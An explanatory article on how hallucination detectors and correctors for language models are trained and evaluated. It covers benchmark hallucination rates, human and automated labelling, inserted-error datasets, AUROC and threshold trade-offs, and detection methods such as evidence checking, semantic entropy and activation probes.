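# Training hallucination detectors and correctors for language models, and judging whether they work

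## What hallucination detectors and correctors are

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or part of a word. This produces fluent sentences but doesn't guarantee that they are true. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source the model was given. A hallucination detector is a second system that scores how likely a model's text is to be a hallucination. A corrector replaces the flagged text with a better statement or withdraws it. Developers usually train both on labelled examples, though they can also use an automated search to look for a design that works.

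### Two kinds of hallucination

Suppose a user pastes a museum's notice into a chatbot. The notice reads, in full: "Our Marie Curie exhibition opens on 3 May and runs until the end of August. Children enter free." The user asks for the details of the exhibition and a line about who Curie was, and the model answers:

> The exhibition opens on 3 May and runs until the end of August. Adult tickets cost £12. Marie Curie, a native of Warsaw, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905.

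The answer contains five claims, or statements that can each be checked on their own. Two of them are hallucinations. The date is a factual error, meaning that it is wrong about the world, since Curie won the physics prize in 1903. Catching this error takes outside knowledge. The ticket price is an unsupported statement because the notice gives no price for adults, so a careful reading of the notice is enough to catch it. The price may be right, but the user has no grounds for relying on it.

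Researchers would start to disagree over the claim about Warsaw. It is true, and the user asked for something about Curie, so on a sensible reading the model did nothing wrong. But the notice does not mention Warsaw, and many studies check every claim only against the source. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Faithfulness to the source was by far the most common standard. Only seven papers checked outputs against outside knowledge, eleven left the standard unclear, and five did not define hallucination. Definitions also differed on whether a claim must contradict the standard to count as a hallucination or merely lack support from it, and on how many types of error to distinguish.

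The measured hallucination rate depends heavily on these choices. Counting only claims that contradict the notice gives the museum answer a rate of 0%, since none of its five claims conflicts with the notice. Counting claims that are false about the world gives 20%. Counting every claim the notice doesn't support, including the one about Warsaw, gives 60%. Checking claims about the exhibition against the notice and claims about Curie against general knowledge, as fits the request, gives 40%. Scoring whole answers instead of claims, and counting an answer as hallucinated if any part of it is, gives 100%.

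Researchers also disagree about which errors count as hallucinations. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include logically contradictory content in their definition. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, exclude faulty reasoning, such as writing 1+1=3, which they consider a different kind of mistake. They are also wary of tests that check only whether a model keeps to a supplied document, because such tests partly measure how well it follows instructions. One way around the problem is to report the two kinds separately, as HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* did for 37 Chinese and American models. When a study reports only one figure, readers need to check what each study counted before comparing that figure with another study's.

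### How often current models hallucinate

So there is no single current rate, and the best recent figures measure different things. For factual recall, the newest figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test with questions from fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Models may decline to answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads, with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model got about 12% wrong. It declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%.

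The same test also has a measure called the hallucination rate, which is different from that 12%. Artificial Analysis defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. For Claude Fable 5.2, that is 12 out of 21, or roughly 57%. The model is wrong on about one question in eight, but when it fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than it holds back. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%, even though it has a tiny fraction of the parameters of the leading systems. A model can keep this rate low by declining often as well as by knowing a lot.

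Recall has improved quickly. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The current version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the gain is, if anything, larger than the rise to 67 suggests.

Hallucination rates are far higher when models write at length on specialised subjects and have to cite their sources. Fan and colleagues' HalluHard benchmark has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. A second language model writes two follow-up questions for each, to imitate a real conversation, and every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with citations. A grader, meaning a language model that labels claims as supported or not, then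 takes up to five claims from each response, searches the web, and opens the cited source in full where it can. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source does not exist as described or does not support the claim.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated at an average rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, the rates were 53.8% and 38.2%. These models are about a year old and well behind the best of late 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to what a user would see today, but we can still use them to see where errors occur. On the research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a missing or wrong reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still lacked support in the cited source. With search, GPT-5.2's shares were 6.4% and 51.6%. One claim in the benchmark describes a collection of questions as covering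 "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites a real paper, with the right authors and date, but that paper requires answers that do not change over time. Checking only that the cited paper exists would miss this error.

Search did not help everywhere. Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in coding with search (29.0%) than without it (25.7%), as did GPT-5.2 on legal cases (35.6% against 33.5%). In a side experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models tended to decline questions about invented artworks and papers but guess about real, little-known ones. They hypothesize that obscure subjects, unlike invented ones, leave some trace in the training data, enough to make a guess worthwhile. Errors also accumulated over a conversation in the domains that call for citations, where between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first response reappeared in later ones.

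Two postgraduates labelled more than 120 claims by hand, and the grader matched their agreed verdict on whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time. An error of that size could shift a rate by several points, but it could not account for the gap between HalluHard and LongFact, an easier test of long answers about well-documented topics. Fan and colleagues note that models of the GPT-5 family can get down to a rate of around 1% on LongFact without web browsing. The same family ranged from 65% to 85% on HalluHard.

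Developers also publish their own figures, which can be harder to interpret. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a rate of 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, against 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The page also describes Astra as three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. The two benchmark rates differ by about the same factor, so the benchmark probably covers the model's statements about itself, not errors about the world in general. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that Astra's listed rate changed from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% in little more than a day. OpenAI attributed such changes to noise of "a few percentage points", which is as large as the rate itself. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the accompanying technical document did not give the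 number of test items.

### From a model's answer to a corrected one

A detector and a corrector usually work in sequence. For the museum answer, the system first splits the text into its five claims. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "Adult tickets cost £12" becomes "Adult tickets for the museum's Marie Curie exhibition cost £12". Fan and colleagues gave up splitting for computer code and judged whole responses instead, because a function defined elsewhere in the conversation looks invented when a grader searches the web for it in isolation. Some detectors skip the splitting and mark spans, the exact stretches of text at fault, which here would be "£12" and "1905".

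The detector then gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the claim is more likely to be a hallucination. The scores below are invented. The middle column shows the verdicts of a careful human checker, which the detector does not see. Obtaining such verdicts on a large scale is a separate problem.

| Claim | Verdict | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| The exhibition opens on 3 May | Correct | 0.05 |
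| It runs until the end of August | Correct | 0.10 |
| Adult tickets cost £12 | Hallucination (unsupported) | 0.40 |
| Curie was a native of Warsaw | Correct | 0.60 |
| Curie won the physics prize in 1905 | Hallucination (factual error) | 0.90 |

The most common summary of scores like these is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct claim. Two hallucinations and three correct claims make six pairs. The wrong date scores higher than all three correct claims, and the ticket price scores higher than the two exhibition dates but not Warsaw. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83, where 0.5 would be guessing and 1.0 perfect. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

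To act on the scores, the developer has to choose a threshold above which the system flags a claim. Three further measures depend on that choice. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are hallucinations, and recall is the share of hallucinations that the system flags. The false-positive rate is the share of correct claims that the system flags.

| Threshold | Claims flagged | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
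|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1905 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.5 | 1905, Warsaw | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.3 | 1905, Warsaw, £12 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |

Once the verdicts are known, 0.3 is clearly a better threshold than 0.5, because it catches more hallucinations without adding false alarms. But a developer has to choose the threshold from earlier labelled examples and then apply it to answers that nobody has checked. The base rate, which is the proportion of claims that are hallucinations, is 40% here. When it is lower, precision falls, even if the detector separates true claims from false ones as well as before.

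Suppose the developer sets the threshold at 0.5. The corrector then receives the date and the birthplace, and can replace, retract or keep each claim. Replacement is the most useful repair and the hardest, because a high score marks 1905 as doubtful but doesn't supply the correct year, 1903. The corrector has to find that year from a search or from its own training. Retraction is easier because the corrector only has to drop the year or say that it is uncertain. If the claim was flagged by mistake, the corrector should keep it, provided it can recognise the false alarm. The system then shows the user either a silently revised answer or the original with the doubtful spans highlighted. With highlighting, the user decides what to believe.

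A detector's score, a corrector's score and the truthfulness of the text a reader receives are three different quantities, and the central difficulty in this field is that success on one does not guarantee success on the next. Suppose the corrector changes 1905 to 1903 and deletes Warsaw because it finds no support for it in the notice. The detector's AUROC is 0.83. The corrector has fixed the only real error that reached it, a success rate of 100%. The reader now has four claims, and one of them, the ticket price, is still a hallucination. The share of hallucinated claims has fallen from 40% to 25%, but the answer has lost a true fact. If the corrector had written 1904 instead, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but two of the four claims would be hallucinations, a higher share than in the model's original answer.

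## Labelling text as true or fabricated

The verdicts in the museum example came from an imaginary checker. A developer training a real detector needs thousands of such verdicts and can get them in three ways. People can look up the claims, a grader can search the web for them, or the developer can insert errors into correct text. False examples cost much more to obtain than correct text, which encyclopaedias supply almost for free, so it would be convenient if a detector could learn from correct text alone.

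### Why correct text is not enough

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, treat hallucination detection as a problem in learning theory. They define a world as the set of statements that are true in it. The detector starts with a list of possible worlds, which may be infinite, and is not told which one is real. It then receives true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model would produce a given statement. After each step, it guesses whether the model hallucinates, meaning that the model can produce at least one statement that is false in the real world. The detector succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

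Karbasi and colleagues prove that, even on these generous terms, detecting hallucinations from true statements alone is exactly as hard as working out which world is real. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that this is impossible for most collections of worlds, because true examples can't rule out a world that contains every true statement and some false ones as well.

A small case shows how this defeats a detector. Number the statements 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that either all of them are true or only the first few are, up to some unknown point. The model produces all of them, so it hallucinates unless everything is true. An adversary now shows the detector statement 1 over and over. If that were the only truth, the detector would have to conclude at some stage that the model hallucinates, so it must eventually say so. The adversary then moves on to statement 2, waits for the same verdict,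 moves on to 3, and never stops. Every statement appears in the end, which means that everything is true and the model is blameless, yet the detector has accused it infinitely often. (The paper's own illustration uses sets of multiples, such as the even numbers, and asserts that no detector exists for them. This is a slip, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually identifies the right set. The theorem does not depend on it.)

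Labelled errors make it possible to detect hallucinations for every countable collection of worlds. If every statement eventually arrives with a correct label, the detector only has to check whether the model produces any statement labelled false. It flags a hallucinating model after a finite time and never flags a truthful one.

The theorem is a weak guide to practice. It concerns a verdict on a whole model, not on a single claim, and doesn't bound how many examples the detector needs. The detector in the proof doesn't generalise from its examples, because it flags a model only when a statement the model produces appears on the list labelled "false". Karbasi and colleagues take the result as support for feedback from human experts, but the proof works equally well whoever supplies the labels, as long as the labels are right. If one true statement is labelled "false" and the model produces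 it, the detector will permanently judge a truthful model to be hallucinating. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection is possible with noisy labels, which are the only kind developers can get.

### People who look claims up

The best-known set of human labels is *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents found by a search. The researchers collected 2,965 tasks: everyday questions with three retrieved passages each, news articles to summarise, and records of restaurants and bars to turn into short descriptions. Six models responded to each task, giving 17,790 responses.

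The annotators had degrees in English, communications or similar subjects and were paid $25 an hour. They saw the source beside all six responses, marked each span that the source contradicted or did not support, and recorded whether the fault was evident or subtle. Two annotators labelled each response independently, and a third review settled considerable differences. The two agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination. This is strong agreement, because 43.1% of responses contained one, and two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. Agreement on the exact spans was lower, at 78.8%.

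One published example shows why labelling is slow. According to the source, 3D ultrasounds are best performed between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30. The model recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". This is labelled an evident conflict, but a hurried reader could easily miss it.

Niu and colleagues also labelled claims like the one about Warsaw, which are true but absent from the source, as hallucinations, reasoning that models often get such details wrong. They added a tag to those that may be true, so that anyone who prefers a different definition can filter on it. This is better than imposing one definition on all users.

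If an annotator needs five minutes per response, two readings of each response cost about $4.20, and labelling a set the size of RAGTruth costs about $74,000. Checking claims against the open web would take longer. Human labelling therefore suits test sets, and training sets where the source is short and already available. Such sets stay in use for a long time. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) still tests on RAGTruth, whose responses come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. About 14% of GPT-4's responses contained a hallucination, against 66% of Mistral's, so recognising a model's style helps considerably in guessing whether a response contains one.

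### A grader with web search

When a model answers from memory, there is no source to compare the answer with, so someone has to search for evidence on every name and date. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a language model for this search in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They began with the 2,280 questions of LongFact and wrote a set ten times larger, LongFact++. It has 20 questions on each of about 1,000 narrow topics, plus requests for biographies, research summaries with references, and accounts of landmark American court cases. Famous cases worked better because models often refused to discuss obscure ones.

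The researchers prompt the model under study to write a long answer to each question, with as many specific details as possible. Claude Sonnet 4 then copies out the names, dates, places, quantities and citations, searches the web for each, and labels it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers count the last two as hallucinations. They discard any copied span that doesn't appear word for word in the answer, because Sonnet 4 occasionally fact-checks a sentence that the answer never contained.

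Labelling one answer costs about $0.70 and takes about 45 seconds, and many answers can be labelled in parallel. Labelling the 22,000 long answers in the training data cost roughly $15,000. The method is best used for long, open-ended answers, which no other method labels as cheaply. But the grader treats missing evidence as a hallucination, so it labels some true but obscure facts as errors. A detector trained on these labels therefore partly learns to flag whatever is hard to find online. The method also focuses on names and dates, which makes it a poor fit for some errors. "Elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" may be false even though the academy and the year both exist. The grader often marks the whole phrase in such cases, but the method is not designed to detect faulty reasoning.

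Obeso and colleagues tested the labels in two ways. First, a person checked 50 spans without seeing the grader's verdicts and agreed with the grader on 84% of them. With a sample this small, the true figure could plausibly be between about 71% and 92%. Second, the researchers had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages and insert 904 known errors. The grader found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged spans. All the errors it missed were ones it never picked out for checking. This second test was probably too easy, as the researchers acknowledge, because facts from Wikipedia are simpler to verify than what models make up.

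### Errors inserted into correct text

Developers who insert errors deliberately do not need to look anything up, because they already know where each error is and what the original text said. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built one of the broadest collections of this kind in *HAD*. They took correct outputs from existing datasets for question answering, summarising, dialogue, story writing, arithmetic and other tasks. For each of 11 error categories, they drew 10,000 items and gave GPT-4o a definition of the category and three examples. GPT-4o then altered a single span in each item, making five attempts per item. It also checked the results against written criteria, and 82.3% passed.

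The filter left 90,088 altered texts. The training set has 90,172 texts, but the proportions that Xu and colleagues report imply that only about 60,000 of them are altered and about 30,000 are correct.

For the test set, HADTest, two of the researchers independently checked 1,240 altered texts drawn from the constructed data. They agreed 80.56% of the time, and only 66.37% of the texts met the criteria without editing. They edited some of the failures and dropped the rest, which left 1,124 altered texts. They then added the same number of correct texts, for a total of 2,248. The researchers did not check the training data this way. If its quality is similar, about a third of its altered texts have a flaw, such as a second error or the wrong category.

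The table gives one of the paper's examples for each category. The last column gives the F1 score that HAD-14B, a detector trained on the data, achieved on that category in HADTest. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are.

| Category | Example of the error | Test items | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task type inconsistency | Removes duplicates from a list instead of adding it up | 40 | 63 |
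| Task requirement inconsistency | Names a narrow category when the task asks for a broad one | 102 | 47 |
| Contradiction with input | Writes "Imposters Syndrome" for "Imposter Syndrome" | 150 | 71 |
| Baseless information | Adds a squirrel while correcting a sentence about a dog | 127 | 85 |
| Information omission | Drops the dog's "foe" from the same sentence | 95 | 71 |
| Contradiction within output | A White Grapefruit Mule becomes a Red one | 152 | 74 |
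| Structural incoherence | Lists the same quarter cup of milk twice | 197 | 90 |
| Factual recall error | Puts the footballer Messi at Barcelona "now" | 66 | 36 |
| Factual inference error | Has computers colouring older cartoons | 54 | 27 |
| Fabricated entity | Explains turquoise seas by a "Sapphire Lattice" of crystals | 74 | 81 |
| Fictional attribution | Gives Tsar Nicholas II secret talks with Britain | 67 | 70 |

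Several of these are not hallucinations in the ordinary sense, since leaving out a detail does not add a false claim. The detector did best when the fault was visible in the text itself, as with a repeated ingredient, and worst when recognising it required knowledge of the world. The invented "Sapphire Lattice" was much easier to catch than a real club in the wrong year, although readers are more likely to believe the second kind of mistake. The Messi example also shows that labels can become outdated, because the same answer was once correct.

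Inserted errors differ from the ones models make on their own. A model tends to hallucinate about things its training barely covered, and its guess is usually plausible. An inserted error can appear anywhere, including in facts that most models get right. Each altered text in HAD contains one inserted error, whereas the flawed responses in RAGTruth contain nearly two hallucinated spans on average, and these are far more often unsupported additions than contradictions. Inserting errors can also leave traces of editing. GPT-4o edited only the altered texts in HAD, so a detector could score well by recognising GPT-4o's wording.

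The danger is clearest in the dataset from *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,336 news summaries, about two thirds of which have a short description inserted after a name, as in "Belfast, a city in America". A detector could find nearly all the insertions by flagging every such description, without using any facts about Belfast. Qi and colleagues warn that a model trained on this pattern could overfit to it.

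HAD-14B's results fit this concern. It classified 89.1% of HADTest correctly. On HaluEval, an older benchmark, it beat GPT-4o on the dialogue, question-answering and summarising parts, which consist largely of deliberately generated errors. It scored lower than GPT-4o on the part with ordinary model responses, 79.9% against 81.3%. Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to the use of real responses and partly to the wider range of tasks, and they acknowledge that synthetic errors cannot capture the full variety of natural ones. Inserted errors remain useful for covering rare categories, measuring how many errors a grader misses, and training correctors, which requires the right answer alongside the wrong one.

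### How far to trust the labellers

A grader given a source still uses knowledge from its training. Qi and colleagues designed a set of summaries to expose this. A third of the summaries add a true description that the source lacks ("Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom"), a third add a false one, and the rest add nothing. The grader must sort them into these three groups. GPT-4o's average F1 was 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random answers. When it reasoned step by step, it was more likely to accept the true additions as faithful to the source.

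The researchers then read 30 of GPT-4o's mistakes. In 19 of them, it had reported no hallucination, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it assumed that the source contained the addition. In nine, it had called a true addition false because it lacked evidence, and the other two were reasoning errors. Having it retrieve evidence from both the source and a knowledge base corrected between 9 and 11 of the 19. GPT-4o is now an old model, but a newer grader with wider knowledge has more opportunities to rely on that knowledge instead of the source. In the museum example, it could accept Warsaw even when asked only whether the notice supports the claim.

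Graders can also make the opposite error and flag accurate responses. When Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo to find the responses in RAGTruth that contained hallucinations, it caught 97.9% of them, but people had found no hallucinations in more than half of the responses it flagged.

The best available current figure for agreement with people is the 87.9% that Fan and colleagues reported in 2026 for the HalluHard grader. That is no worse than the agreement between the two researchers who checked HADTest, or between RAGTruth's annotators on spans, although the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. Agreement between graders is weaker evidence. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with the larger Claude Opus 4 changed the AUROC of Obeso and colleagues' detectors by only about 0.01, but two models from the same developer may well make the same mistakes.

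Agreement with human labellers is reassuring only if the labellers are right, and fluent text makes them less careful. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". The participants were not trained annotators with a source beside them, so the finding applies only indirectly to labelling. Still, it is a reason to give labellers isolated claims and the evidence for them, instead of asking whether a whole answer seems right.

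### How label errors limit a perfect detector

If 200 of 1,000 claims are hallucinations, a grader with the error rates from the altered Wikipedia passages would correctly label 80.6% of the hallucinations (about 161) and wrongly flag 15.8% of the correct claims (about 126).

| | Grader says hallucination | Grader says correct |
|---|---|---|
| 200 hallucinations | 161 | 39 |
| 800 correct claims | 126 | 674 |

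Now test a perfect detector, one that flags exactly the 200 hallucinations, against the grader's labels. It agrees with the grader on 161 + 674 = 835 claims, so its accuracy appears to be 83.5%. Its precision appears to be 161 out of 200, or 80.5%, and its recall only 161 out of 287, or 56%. Its AUROC comes out at 0.75. (In LongFact++, the errors that the grader misses get no label at all and drop out of the test. Without those 39 claims, the apparent accuracy would be 86.9%.)

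A detector that copied every one of the grader's mistakes would appear to be 100% accurate, although its real accuracy was 83.5%. This is a particular risk if the same grader labels both the training data and the test. Label errors also shrink the differences between detectors. A detector that is right 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the grader's and equally common among true and false claims, would appear to be right 76.8% of the time. It would appear to be less than seven points behind the perfect detector, when the real gap is ten.

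The problem grows as models improve. If only 50 of the 1,000 claims were hallucinations, the same grader would catch 40 of them and wrongly flag 150 correct claims. Nearly four in five of the examples labelled as hallucinations would then be true.

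## Training a detector

A developer with labelled claims still has to choose the detector's input. It could be a document relevant to the claim, the probabilities the language model assigned to its own words, or the model's internal activations as it generated them. This choice limits which errors the detector can catch. For example, a detector without access to the museum's notice can't directly check that the notice gives no price for adults.

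### Comparing claims with evidence

An evidence checker takes a claim and a passage and predicts whether the passage supports the claim. Researchers say that a passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is. Much of the early work used FEVER, a dataset that Thorne and colleagues published in 2018, which labels each passage as supporting a claim, refuting it or not settling it. The usual checker is a small language model that gives a probability to each of the three labels, and training raises the probability of the right one. The right label for the claim about £12 tickets is that the notice doesn't settle it.

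Each check takes little compute because it needs only one pass through a small model, and the design is still in use. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) fine-tunes ModernBERT, a compact model built to analyze text rather than generate it. Its threshold is 0.68, the value that gave the highest F1 on a separate set of labelled examples.

When a claim comes without a source, the detector has to find one. Most tools that can search follow the same routine for every claim. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Small Model Learn to Look Before It Leaps?*, instead trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to plan each check. They first had a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, work through labelled examples in four roles. A planner writes a plan for checking the claim, and an actor carries it out with tools such as a search engine and a calculator. A critic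 scores the run. If the run fails, a reflector writes down what went wrong, and the planner reads the most relevant of these notes before later attempts.

The score for a run is

A = R − V − 0.1N

where R records whether the verdict was right, V is the critic's score for the plan, and N is the number of tool calls. If a right verdict counts as 1 and the critic gave the plan 0.5, a run with three calls scores 0.2 and a run with six scores −0.1. The researchers kept only runs with a right verdict and a positive score, and fine-tuned the small models to reproduce the plans, reasoning and tool calls in them. Text that came back from the tools did not count towards the training loss, so the small models did not learn to write search results themselves. A small critic also learned to predict A from the plan alone. In use, a plan with a predicted score below zero goes back for revision before any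 search takes place.

The version built on Qwen2.5-7B was right 69.9% of the time across three benchmarks, against 62.6% for HaluAgent, an earlier detector with a fixed routine. It took 18.5 seconds per check on average, compared with 12.3. The breakdown by type of answer is less encouraging:

| Benchmark | Hallucinations caught | Correct answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 79% | 30% |
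| MMLU-Pro | 86% | 49% |
| XTRUST | 81% | 49% |

Bao and colleagues argue that their detector's gains do not come from a bias towards flagging. But on MMLU-Pro, it caught 35 percentage points more hallucinations than HaluAgent and cleared 8 points fewer correct answers, so it was both better at detection and more prone to flagging. A detector that flags half of all correct answers could help choose which answers a person should review, but it would be a poor basis for deleting text automatically.

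Citations are the easiest case, because a checker can look up whether the cited work exists. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes Mellea-LRC, which extracts the case citations from a legal document, verifies that each is authentic, and then checks that the case supports the text that cites it. Its developers tested it on 26 public court filings with false citations, and it takes about eight minutes per document. The announcement gives no error rates. These would matter most for the last step, because looking up a case name is nearly mechanical, but deciding what the case establishes requires the same judgement as any other evidence check.

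### Measuring the model's uncertainty

Searching for evidence is slow, and for many claims there is little to find. Uncertainty scores avoid the search by using only the language model's own output. They need labelled examples only to choose a threshold.

The simplest score is the probability of the answer. A language model gives a probability to each token, meaning a word or part of a word, based on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

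log P(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token N)

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give an answer with a probability of 0.36. Long answers therefore have low probabilities even when they are right, and developers usually correct for this by averaging the tokens' log probabilities. A right answer can still score low if there are many ways to word it. A model may put most of its probability on answers that say Curie won the physics prize in 1903, but spread it over dozens of phrasings, so that each one has a low probability.

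Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by grouping answers that mean the same thing. They ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question, and another language model, GPT-3.5, judges whether they do. The semantic entropy is then

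H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where c ranges over the groups and p(c) is the probability of group c. In the simplest version, p(c) is just the share of the sampled answers that fall into the group. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked in which year Curie won the physics prize:

| Meaning | Answers | p(c) | −p(c) log p(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 1905 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1911 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
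| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

With natural logarithms, H is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers gave the same year and 2.30 if they gave ten different years. Without the grouping, ten different phrasings of "1903" would also score 2.30. Farquhar and colleagues' main version weights the groups by token probabilities instead of counting answers. The two versions perform similarly, and counting also works for models whose developers don't release probabilities.

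The method gives each question a single score, so users who saw different answers, such as "1905" and "1903", would get the same warning. For longer texts, it splits the text into claims, writes questions that each claim might answer, and samples new answers to those questions.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy without the grouping. The grouping can go wrong. For example, a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method treated these as different meanings and raised a false alarm. It also takes considerable computation, because each question needs ten extra answers and up to 90 entailment checks.

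Sampling could catch the museum's ticket price if the model invents a different price each time, but not an error that the model repeats. Ten answers of "1905" would have an entropy of 0 whether or not 1905 is correct. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next.

### Reading the model's activations

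As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The function σ turns any total into a probability, so a total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts w and b to make p high for hallucinations and low for everything else. For Llama 3.3 70B, training fits 8,193 numbers and leaves the model's 70 billion parameters unchanged.

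In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced SAPLMA, an influential early probe for truth. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, mostly by filling in sentences with values from tables. To make a false statement, they used a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). They ran each statement through a language model and trained a classifier, with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, to predict from the model's activations whether the statement was true. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning about one subject. Accuracy averaged 71% with OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama 2 7B. The same classifier reached only 54% with sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller model. Later researchers found SAPLMA fragile when the statements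 changed form, so the paper's title overstates what the probe can do.

The developer also has to choose a layer. Azaria and Mitchell expected early layers to represent basic features of the text and the last ones to concentrate on predicting the next word. With OPT-6.7B, the 20th of 32 layers was the best of the five they tried, and the last was the worst, at 64%. *LUMOS* (2026), which applies SAPLMA to multiple-choice questions, compares layers and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on held-out examples. Choosing the layer on the test examples would inflate the result.

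Obeso and colleagues skip the comparison and use a layer 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Their probe scores every token as the model writes it, using the search-based labels they collected for names, dates and citations. Giving every token in a hallucinated span the label "hallucinated" would be misleading, since in "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. They therefore combine two losses:

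loss = (1 − ω) × (loss over all tokens) + ω × (loss over the highest-scoring token in each span)

As ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, the objective changes. At first, the probe learns from every token, with tokens inside labelled spans given ten times the weight. Later, it has to give a high score to only one token in each hallucinated span, but a low score to every token in a correct span.

A more powerful version also trains LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights in the layers that feed the probe. The adapters can change what the language model writes. In Llama 3.1 8B, a penalty for departing from the original word probabilities largely prevented this, and the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.89. The table shows AUROCs for the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

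| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

These results reverse an earlier finding by Farquhar and colleagues that semantic entropy did much better than a linear probe, which scored only 0.69. But they trained their probe on 400 examples from each dataset, whereas Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 responses. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. The advantage of probes is clearest on long answers, where Obeso and colleagues had to adapt semantic entropy to a task it was not designed for. On short trivia questions with the smaller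 Llama 3.1 8B, a simple uncertainty score based on single tokens scored higher (0.94) than the linear probe (0.92).

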